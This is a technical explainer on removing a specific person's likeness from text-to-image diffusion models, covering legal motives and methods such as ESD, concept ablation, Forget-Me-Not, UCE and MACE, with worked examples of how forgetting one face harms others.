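# Removing a Person's Likeness from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models: Measuring Forgetting and Its Cost in Image Quality

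## What it means for an image model to forget a person

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description. A prompt that names a famous actor or politician yields a recognisable face. Identity unlearning is the attempt to change a model so that it stops drawing one chosen person, the *target*, while everything else it draws stays the same. Researchers compare the *original model* with the *edited model* that results from this change. Most of their experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) anyone can download.

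### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, because working on pixels takes far more computation. An autoencoder converts between the two, using an encoder to compress a picture into a latent and a decoder to turn a latent back into a picture. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel colour image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is 48 times fewer values.

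Training starts from an image and its caption. The procedure encodes the image as a latent $z_0$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportions through $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At small $t$ the latent is almost clean, and at the last step almost nothing but noise remains. The network (a type called a U-Net, with weights $\theta$) receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption $c$, and has to estimate the noise that went in. This estimate is the *noise prediction*, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. Training adjusts the weights to shrink its average squared distance from the true noise:

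$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats this for a few dozen steps. The decoder then turns the result into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so any claim that a model can or cannot draw someone is a claim about a batch of images.

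The words enter through a text encoder, which in early Stable Diffusion is the text half of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a vector. *Cross-attention* layers inside the U-Net then let every position in the latent draw on those vectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, an early paper on making these models forget, write the operation as

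$$h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The image features supply the queries $Q$, the token vectors supply the keys $K$ and values $V$, and $d$ is the dimension of each query and key. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each position in the image matches each token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the value vectors. Where the token "Musk" scores high, its value vector strongly influences what the network draws.

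Left at that, the model tends to follow the prompt rather loosely. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed what has become the usual remedy in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). For some of the training examples the procedure swaps the caption for an empty placeholder, the null token $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the sampler computes both predictions and combines them. In the form that appears in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), the rule is

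$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The guidance scale $s$ multiplies the term in brackets, which is what the prompt adds to the prediction. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the model uses the plain prompted prediction. Above 1, according to *Generative Models* (2026), the model also moves away from the unprompted prediction. Some papers, such as *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024), use the equivalent $(1+g)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - g\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, where $g = s-1$. A reported guidance of 7 can therefore mean either $s=7$ or $s=8$.

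At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, the sampler multiplies any difference the target's name still makes by 7.5. An edit that only weakens the link between the name and the face may therefore work at a low guidance scale and fail at a higher one.

### How a name comes to produce a face

Stable Diffusion learned famous people's faces from a very large collection of captioned images scraped from the web, in which those people appear many times under their own names. When a caption contains "Elon Musk", the network's error is smaller if removing the noise it predicts would leave Musk's features, so training adjusts the weights towards that prediction. After enough such examples, the vectors for the name steer the cross-attention layers towards his face. The model usually learns no such link for a private person with only a few uncaptioned photos online.

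Sometimes the model keeps more than a general likeness. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that got Stable Diffusion to produce images that closely match its training examples.

The weights that produce the target's face also produce everyone else's, so a person can't be deleted from a model like a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by computer scientists and lawyers, stresses that no method can cleanly locate one training example in a model's parameters and remove it. Any change big enough to disturb one face is likely to affect others, which is why removing a person can make the model's other images worse.

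### Why people want a face removed

A model that can draw a person on request can also draw them in situations that never happened. People may use it to show an actor endorsing a product she has never used, or to fabricate nudes of a private person and circulate them. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can add a filter, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. A change to the weights is included in every download of the edited model, but it doesn't affect copies of the original that people already have.

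Another motive is legal. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to demand that organisations erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as the public interest. Unlearning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed.

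The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted an opinion in December 2024 that leaves those authorities to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. To qualify, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model, or extract that data through queries. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from France's authority, the CNIL, applies the law to a model if someone could extract personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used. For erasure requests aimed at the model itself, the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* allows disproportionate complexity and cost to be taken into account. The trade publication PPC Land reports in *cnil finalizes recommendations for ai system development under gdpr* that the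 CNIL accepts periodic retraining that covers many requests at once, and requires robust output filters or similar measures where retraining would be disproportionate.

Two EDPB drafts followed in July 2026. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) confirm that the GDPR applies when developers scrape personal data for training, and list measures against memorisation among the possible safeguards. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October.

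None of this requires a developer to edit weights, but a legal test based on extraction is stricter than checking whether the person's name still produces their face.

Retraining from scratch without the person's photos is the obvious way to comply with an erasure request, and papers on unlearning often call it the "gold standard", but it is rarely practical for a web-scale model. It discards all the earlier training, and Bogen and colleagues describe the expense as often prohibitive at today's model sizes. Thousands of people might make requests, and each request would need a new run unless the developer batched them. The deadlines are also short. California's privacy law, for example, allows 45 days, extendable to 90.

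It is also unclear which files to delete. A portrait of the target obviously counts, but a family photo with four other people in it, or a street scene with the target in the background, may not. Software that searches for images of the target also misses some. The target can help the search by supplying a picture of themselves, as the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* mentions, but this doesn't settle which photos to delete. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues report that their method can make Stable Diffusion forget Elon Musk in about 30 seconds. This difference in effort explains most of the interest in methods that edit an existing model.

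### Three goals under one word

People use "unlearning" for three different aims, and a model can achieve one of them while missing the others.

*Data removal* means that particular photos no longer influence the weights. The standard is a model retrained on everything except those photos. Some faster methods come with a mathematical proof that the edited model is close to the retrained one. But Bogen and colleagues point out that researchers developed nearly all of these methods for classifiers and similar systems, and that they do not carry over easily to generative models.

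*Reference matching* means that the edited model behaves statistically like the *retrained reference*, a model trained in the same way but without any of the target's data. The edited model could not match the reference image for image, because even two training runs on identical data end in different weights and different pictures.

*Suppression* means that the person's face stops appearing in the outputs, regardless of what remains in the weights. Most unlearning work on generative models aims at this, including that of Zhang and colleagues, who define forgetting as separating the prompt from the visual content. Suppression has a loose legal precedent in a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which required Google to hide certain links from searches on a person's name without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

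Removing images from the training data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing what they show. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey because the data included people's own snapshots from places like Disney World. A model could likewise learn a person's face from photos missed in the search for their images.

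The opposite failure, in which the face disappears but the model still looks nothing like the reference, is more important for identity unlearning. Token blacklisting, the crudest method that Zhang and colleagues consider, fails this way. It wipes the vectors for the target's name from the model's vocabulary. If the target is Hillary Clinton, a prompt with her name no longer produces her face, so suppression has worked on that prompt. But the blacklisted model keeps its entire U-Net unchanged, whereas a retrained reference would have no trace of her in its weights. A user can search for a new vector that brings her face back, a procedure called inversion, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that blacklisting "doesn't forget anything in actuality".

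However, inversion can also teach a model a face it has never seen, which is what it was designed to do. Recovering a person's face is therefore little evidence that the model retained it, unless the same search works less well on a reference model retrained without that person's images.

Images of Bill Clinton provide a second way to tell the two models apart. The reference model would draw him normally because its training data would include his photos. The blacklisted model may not, because his name shares a token with hers. Zhang and colleagues offer the Clintons as an illustration and don't measure the effect. Whatever the removal method, a test that only checks for the target's face cannot distinguish a model that was never trained on the person from one that can no longer use a word in the person's name.

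### Where researchers test it

Experiments fall into three settings, which differ in how the person gets into the model.

The most common test setup uses celebrities in a model trained on web images. The model can already generate a celebrity's likeness from their name, so researchers don't have to teach it the face first, and celebrity-recognition software can score the results automatically. However, few researchers can afford to train the reference for comparison, which is the same model trained without that person's images.

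Private individuals need a different approach, because the model doesn't know them. The researcher first teaches it the face, usually with DreamBooth, a fine-tuning procedure (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a little new data). DreamBooth needs only three to five photos. It pairs them with a prompt that attaches a rare token to a general noun, such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" meant almost nothing to the model beforehand. Training then continues on these pairs until the rare token works as a name. With so few photos there is a risk that the model comes to draw every person with the new face. DreamBooth counters this by having the original model generate ordinary images for "a photo of a person" and training on those at the same time:

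$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{name}})\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{\text{class}})\big\|^2$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce the person's face. The second uses the generated images, marked with a prime, to preserve the model's general concept of a person, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's strength. DreamBooth changes all of the network's weights, so each new person requires storing another full copy of the network. Textual Inversion and LoRA instead train a small set of added weights.

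This setting resembles a real form of misuse, in which someone collects a few pictures of an acquaintance from social media. The retrained reference also takes little compute here, because the researcher only has to repeat the fine-tuning without the target's photos.

The remaining setting involves generators that take a face as input. An encoder network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, which guide the image generation in place of a name. Such a generator can reproduce someone who appears nowhere in its training data. Deleting the person's photos from the training data or matching a retrained reference therefore doesn't help, because a model trained without those photos would reproduce the person just as well from the input photograph. Of the three goals, only suppression still makes sense, and it has to act on the face itself.

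The *forget set* contains the prompts, images or identities to remove, for example "a portrait of Johnny Depp" and several dozen variants. The *retain set* contains those for which the model's output should stay the same. The edited model still has to draw something when a prompt names the target, so most methods train it towards a substitute, called the *anchor*, such as a generic man or another face. A *neighbour* is a person or concept that the model represents as close to the target and that the removal may damage.

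The choice of anchor alone can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to replace Johnny Depp with unrelated images of "a photo of man", visual details from those images appeared in the model's pictures of other concepts. Whether an experiment detects such damage depends on its retain set. If the set contained only dogs and landscapes, the results could show no change even if the model no longer produced recognizable likenesses of other actors.

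## How a person is removed by changing the model's weights

Suppose a developer has downloaded Stable Diffusion and wants it to stop drawing Brad Pitt, but has neither the original training images nor the computing power to retrain the model from scratch. Researchers published most of the standard methods for this situation in 2023 and 2024, and newer methods build on them. Each method specifies what the model should do when a prompt contains the name and which weights may change.

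Two matrices in every cross-attention layer come up repeatedly. The matrix $W_k$ turns each token's vector into a key, and $W_v$ turns it into a value. The words of a prompt reach the U-Net only through these matrices, so changing them can alter what the model generates for "Brad Pitt" without touching the layers that draw skin and hair. However, the change can also affect images of other people, because their names pass through the same matrices.

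### ESD: training away from the name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which needs nothing but the target's name. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy with weights $\theta$. At each training step the second copy partly denoises an image for the prompt "Brad Pitt". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that half-finished latent twice, once with the name and once with no prompt. ESD combines the two predictions into a training target:

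$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_{\text{name}}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the second copy's prediction for the name and this target. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 updates, with one image in each.

A noise prediction in Stable Diffusion contains 16,384 numbers, one for each value in the latent. Suppose that for one of them the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the name, so the name adds 0.3. With $\eta=1$, ESD subtracts that 0.3 from the unprompted value instead, so the training target is $0.2 - (0.5-0.2) = -0.1$. Classifier-free guidance then magnifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$, while the edited model's is $0.2 - 7.5 \times 0.3 =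 -2.05$, provided that its unprompted prediction is still 0.2.

*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, summarises ESD as mapping the target to a blank prompt. This is true only when $\eta=0$. For any larger $\eta$, training pushes the model's prediction past the blank-prompt prediction, in the direction away from the target.

The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. ESD tries to make each image $x$ less likely according to how strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

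$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

If one image has a 0.9 probability of being Brad Pitt and another has 0.01, then at $\eta=1$ the division shifts the odds by a factor of 90 in favour of the second. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the division into a subtraction. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of $\log P(c\mid x)$ equals the gradient of $\log P(x\mid c)$ minus that of $\log P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the negative of such a gradient, so substituting noise predictions for gradients gives the training target above.

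The strength $\eta$ sets how far the training goes, and a higher value does more damage to images of other things. Gandikota and colleagues measured this while removing nudity, not a person. At $\eta=1$ the edit removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. The figures were 88% and 14% at $\eta=3$, and 92% and 34% at $\eta=10$. Going from 1 to 10 therefore removed nine more percentage points of nudity cases but did about five times the damage. These numbers can't be assumed to hold for faces, but a larger $\eta$ will probably still increase both removal and damage, because it involves a larger change to shared weights.

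The method has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the other layers of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed parts of it from other artists' pictures, while ESD-x mostly took effect when the prompt contained Van Gogh's name. ESD-x is therefore the natural choice for a named person. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also prefers it because it does less damage to the remaining concepts. But ESD-x leaves the layers that draw the face unchanged, so a prompt without the name may still produce the face.

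ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw in place of the erased person. Steering the model away from "Brad Pitt" could produce another man or no man at all. *All but One* (2023) criticises the method for this, noting that it tends to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones. ESD can also remove too little. In the tests on objects, ESD-u sometimes removed the crosses from churches but not the buildings.

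ESD's subtraction builds on earlier work that combines concepts by adding and subtracting noise predictions. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) does similar arithmetic during generation without changing the weights. At every step, it computes three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one for the user's prompt and one for a text that describes the unwanted content. The sampler moves towards the second and away from the third. It applies the push away from the third only to those numbers in the latent where a threshold test indicates that the image is heading towards the unwanted content. A warm-up period omits this push from the first steps, which preserves the overall composition, and a momentum term strengthens the push when its direction stays the same across steps. Schramowski and colleagues wrote their description for violence, nudity and similar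 material, but a developer can use a person's name instead. Because the weights are unchanged, anyone who runs the model with an ordinary sampler gets the face back.

### Concept ablation: choosing what to draw instead

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) give the target's name the meaning of another concept, called the anchor. The developer picks an anchor that is broader than the target or similar to it. In their standard example, the target is Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, and the anchor is "cat". For Brad Pitt, the anchor could be "man".

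The procedure starts by having ChatGPT write 200 prompts that contain the anchor. The original model draws 1,000 images from them. Replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt then gives a matching prompt for the target. Training takes one of the cat images, adds noise, and compares the model's predictions for that same noisy latent under the two prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}\; w_t\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{anchor}})\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\,\big\|$$

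Here $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the anchor's prediction as fixed during training, so the target's prediction moves towards the anchor's, not the reverse. If "a photo of a man" gives 0.3 where "a photo of Brad Pitt" gives 0.5, the training target for the name is 0.3, whereas ESD's was −0.1. A second term in the loss trains the model on the cat images with their own prompts. Without it, the meaning of "cat" could drift, because the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word.

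Kumari and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. The first paired the target's prompt with random images of the anchor and trained the model in the usual way. It worked, but it took longer and did more harm to related concepts. The second trained the model to make large errors on images of the target. This penalizes the old output without specifying a replacement, and with enough training the model produced noise. It also harmed related concepts.

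The choice of which weights to change affected how easily users could bypass the edit. When the prompt spelled the name correctly, changing only the text embedding worked about as well as changing the cross-attention layers, or slightly better. But a small spelling mistake brought the original character back. The cross-attention edit still worked despite such mistakes, which is useful for people's names because users often misspell them.

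The process takes about five minutes per concept, but the evidence that it works on people is thin. Kumari and colleagues tested it on characters such as Snoopy and R2D2, painters' styles, and images that the model had memorised from its training data. One of the eight memorised images is linked to a prompt containing a person's name, Ann Graham Lotz. Before the edit, 26.5% of the images generated from that prompt closely matched the memorised one, and afterwards none did. That test only detects copies of a single picture, so it would have missed a different but recognisable portrait of her.

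Kumari and colleagues are also more careful about permanence than Gandikota and colleagues, who wrote in the ESD paper that their edit "cannot be circumvented" even by a user who has the weights. Kumari and colleagues state that such a user can restore an ablated concept through further training. They are surely right, since DreamBooth can teach a model a completely new face. They also found weaknesses in the edit itself. After they ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and Monet's style sometimes got slightly worse.

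### Selective Amnesia: protecting the important weights

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, protected the rest of the model differently, using methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network something new without destroying what it already does. Here, the model learns a false association. The original model generates images for "a middle aged man", and training pairs them with the name "Brad Pitt". Afterwards, a prompt with his name produces an ordinary man whom nobody would recognise. Heng and Soh also used "male clown" in place of "a middle aged man" to show that the developer can choose almost any replacement.

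Two safeguards limit the damage. The first is replay: before training starts, the original model generates images of other things, and the training mixes them in with their correct prompts. The second is a penalty on changing weights that matter:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the model's outputs are to weight $i$. If one weight has 100 times the Fisher information of another, changing it by the same amount adds 100 times as much to the penalty. Training therefore mostly changes weights that the rest of the model depends on less. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

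The training objective has a theoretical basis, but it rests on strong assumptions. Heng and Soh wanted to lower the probability that the model assigns to images of the target. For a diffusion model, one can only compute a lower bound on that probability, and lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the probability. They tried this on a small model of handwritten digits, which was a different kind of generator with the same problem. The model kept drawing the zero it was supposed to forget and got worse at the other digits. They then proved that training on substitute images instead cannot raise the average log-probability of the original ones. The proof assumes that the original model fits its data perfectly and that the new training reaches its optimum, conditions no real model meets. It therefore gives a reason to prefer substitutes but doesn't guarantee that a model can no longer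 produce Brad Pitt's likeness.

Both safeguards helped preserve image quality in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Heng and Soh made a diffusion model forget "airplane" and measured the quality of the other nine classes with FID, which compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The original model scored 9.67, and the edited model scored 9.08 with replay and $\lambda=10$, so quality did not drop. Weakening the penalty to $\lambda=1$ raised FID to 19.3, and leaving out replay raised it to 126.

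For Stable Diffusion, the researchers trained the diffusion network and froze the encoder and decoder. Images of celebrities with similar attributes to the target also changed slightly, which they call "concept leakage". They see an advantage in leakage, since an edit that affects similar faces may also work on other prompts for the target. Training only the cross-attention layers can reduce the leakage. Calculating the Fisher information for a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, because each sample requires a sum over all the noise levels.

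### Forget-Me-Not: cutting the attention to the name

The methods so far change what the model predicts. Forget-Me-Not, the method by Zhang and colleagues that removed Elon Musk in about 30 seconds, changes where the model looks. It takes a few pictures of the target, real or generated, adds noise to them and runs the U-Net with a prompt that contains the name. It then collects the attention maps, which record how much weight each position in the image gives to each token. The loss is the sum of the squared weights on the name's tokens:

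$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \big\| A_l^{[\text{name}]} \big\|^2$$

The index $l$ runs over the cross-attention layers. The loss uses no anchor and has no term for the noise prediction. Training can take as few as 35 steps.

The softmax makes the attention weights at each position add up to one, so removing the weight on a person's name gives the other words more influence over the picture. Suppose one position gives a weight of 0.6 to "Musk", 0.1 to "photo" and 0.3 to everything else in the prompt. If the weight on "Musk" falls to zero and the other scores stay the same, "photo" rises to 0.25 and the rest to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues use this effect for what they call concept correction. Their original model drew Daniel Craig for nearly every "James Bond" prompt, and after they suppressed him, other actors who had played the role appeared.

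Without an anchor, the developer has less control over the replacement. The edit also needs tuning by hand. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole U-Net, it broke down after fewer steps than when they trained only its cross-attention layers, sometimes before it had forgotten the concept. After a joint edit to remove Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, they saw small changes of pose and style in pictures of "man" and Bill Gates. They judged this by looking at example images, which are weak evidence of how often such changes happen.

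The loss also has no term that preserves other people's likenesses. Lowering attention to "Musk" changes the matrices that produce keys for every other name, and only the small number of training steps limits that change.

### UCE, and why forgetting one person affects another

Some of the researchers behind ESD went on to replace training with a single calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE, which edits only $W_k$ and $W_v$. The developer supplies a list $E$ of names to erase, each with an anchor, and a list $P$ of names to preserve. Let $c_i$ be the text vector of a name to erase, $c_i^*$ that of its anchor, and $c_j$ that of a name to preserve. UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

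$$\sum_{i \in E} \big\|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*\big\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \big\|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\big\|^2$$

The first sum asks the new matrix to treat "Brad Pitt" as the old one treated "man". The second asks it to treat everyone on the preservation list as before. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

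The computation takes less than a minute. If a name has several tokens, UCE aligns its last token with the anchor's last token.

The formula makes it possible to see exactly why removing one person harms another. Shrink every vector to a single number, so that $W$ is a single number too, and let the old value be 1. The target's input is 1, and the edit should turn its output into 0. A neighbour's input is 0.8, and the output should stay at 0.8. The formula gives

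$$W = \frac{0 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.8}{1^2 + 0.8^2} = \frac{0.64}{1.64} \approx 0.39$$

The target's output is now 0.39, so the edit has only partly erased it. The neighbour's output has dropped from 0.8 to $0.39 \times 0.8 \approx 0.31$. The edit achieved neither goal because the same number would have to be 0 to erase the target and 1 to preserve the neighbour.

Giving one request more importance doesn't solve this, because any setting that forgets more of the target also does more damage to the neighbour. If the target's term counts ten times as much, $W$ falls to $0.64/10.64 \approx 0.06$. This nearly removes the target, but it also cuts the neighbour's output from 0.8 to 0.05. If the neighbour's term counts ten times as much instead, $W$ is $6.4/7.4 \approx 0.86$. The neighbour's output then falls only to 0.69, but the target's falls only from 1 to 0.86.

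Real text vectors have many more dimensions (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4), and this helps a great deal. As long as no name's vector is a combination of the others on the two lists, some matrix satisfies every request exactly. Take two dimensions, with the target at $(1, 0)$, the neighbour at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and an old matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.33 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

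sends the target to $(0, 0)$ and leaves the neighbour where it was. The conflict between those two has disappeared, but a third person who isn't on either list may now pay for it. If that person's vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the new matrix turns it into $(1.07, 0.8)$. Nothing in the calculation asked it to leave this person alone.

The formula inverts a matrix, which is impossible if the lists contain fewer independent vectors than there are dimensions. To fix this, Gandikota and colleagues add one preservation term for each dimension, which also pulls the whole weight matrix towards its old value. The next table gives the first number of each output in the two-dimensional example, since the second never changes. The last column includes the extra terms, with a weight of 0.1.

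| Input | Original | Exact edit | Edit with extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Neighbour on the list (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Person on neither list (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.79 |

The extra terms help the unlisted person but bring back part of the original conflict. The target remains at 0.19, and the neighbour loses some of its output even though it is on the list. The closer two people's vectors are, the larger the change to the matrix needed to separate them, and a larger change is more likely to affect somebody else.

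Gandikota and colleagues' own tests show a similar pattern, although with artists' styles instead of faces. They took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preservation list. With 100 artists erased, FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, against 14.49 for the original model. With 500 erased, it jumped to 72.40. They attribute this to the model needing a critical mass of artists to draw well. Crowding may also contribute, because when many of the 1,000 names have to change, 768 dimensions generally can't accommodate them all exactly. In a separate test, they erased ten artists and checked 100 others who were neither erased nor on the preservation list. Interference with these artists nearly vanished once the preservation list had at least 500 names. A developer who wants to protect other actors should probably list many of them.

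The example covers only the matrices. A U-Net also has nonlinear layers after them, and training methods such as ESD don't solve a least-squares problem of this kind. But these methods also have to find one set of weights that gives a new output for the target and the old output for people with similar vectors.

### MACE: many people at once

An operator with a hundred removal requests could apply any of these methods a hundred times in a row, but later edits may undo earlier ones, and the damage accumulates. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this case, which combines a closed-form edit like UCE's with attention suppression like Forget-Me-Not's.

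Editing only the name can leave traces of the person in other words, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In "Bill Clinton playing guitar", the vector for "guitar" also carries a trace of Clinton. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this mixing by replacing the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the marker that ends the prompt, after which the model still drew a puppy. MACE's first step therefore edits the words around the name. It uses least squares to give "guitar" the key and value it would have in a prompt such as "a person playing guitar". Preservation terms computed from ordinary image captions limit the side effects. This step excludes the vectors of the name itself, since other people are also called "Bill".

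The second step deals with the name. For each person, the original model draws eight images, and segmentation software outlines the person in them. MACE then trains a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to $W_k$ or $W_v$, for 50 steps. The loss resembles Forget-Me-Not's but counts attention to the name only inside the outline:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{name}} \sum_l \big\|A_{t,l}^{i} \odot M\big\|^2$$

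The mask $M$ is 1 where the person is and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two position by position.

MACE also restricts the noise levels at which it trains. When a diffusion model generates an image of Paul Walker, the first steps produce a vague outline that could become almost anyone, including the actor Paul Wesley, and the identity becomes clear only later, when less noise remains. Changing the early predictions could therefore affect images of other people named Paul. MACE trains mostly at noise levels between 200 and 400 out of 1,000, when the outline is in place and the face is forming. SLD's warm-up period also relies on the outline forming before the identity.

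The last step merges the adapters. MACE solves another least-squares problem, looking for a single matrix that gives the same output as each person's adapter for that person's name, and the original output for everything else. Adding up a hundred adapters with small weights would dilute each one and let them interfere with each other.

Lu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking 100 others. The percentages are the share of images in which a celebrity classifier recognised the person named in the prompt.

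| Version | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, merged by weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, trained mostly at later noise levels | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The weighted sum erases almost perfectly, but it also ruins the likenesses of two thirds of the people it should keep. A test of forgetting alone would rank it first. The choice of noise levels improved both forgetting and retention, so better design can reduce the trade-off somewhat, but the full method still lowers the score for retained celebrities by about nine percentage points.

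Training the key and value matrices also has different effects. When Lu and colleagues trained only the value matrices for 50 steps, recognition fell to 0.8% for the erased celebrities, but also to 38.7% for the retained ones. When they trained only the key matrices, the figures were 12.7% and 80.5%. This is probably because keys affect only how much attention a word receives, whereas values supply the content that enters the picture. Training both worked best, but the overall score still declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100. Lu and colleagues expect this decline to limit attempts to erase thousands.

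### What later methods kept and replaced

Researchers still use the early methods as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares ESD-x, concept ablation and UCE with newer methods, though it gives ESD-x 200 updates per step instead of the original 1,000, at a higher learning rate. Later work has mostly kept the early methods' basic equations and added protection for other concepts, or resistance to prompts that get around the edit.

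ESD's loss has no term for anything except the target. *CRCE* (2025), which builds on ESD, calls this a key limitation. Two other successors, AdvUn and Receler, keep ESD's core and add a penalty when the edited model departs from the original on a retain set. Both also train against prompts designed to bring the concept back. AdvUn resisted such prompts best when it edited the text encoder rather than the U-Net. A similar safeguard for concept ablation, gradient projection, uses 200 auxiliary prompts to restrict the direction of each update.

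Erasure methods needed bigger changes to work on newer image generators. Many of these, including Stable Diffusion 3, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the latent) instead of the noise. ESD's published code is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes the incompatibility as fundamental. However, ESD's approach can be adapted. One of the baselines in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies ESD's subtraction to velocities and adds a term that suppresses attention to the target's tokens, much as Forget-Me-Not does. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) replaces the fixed training target with a reward to maximise.

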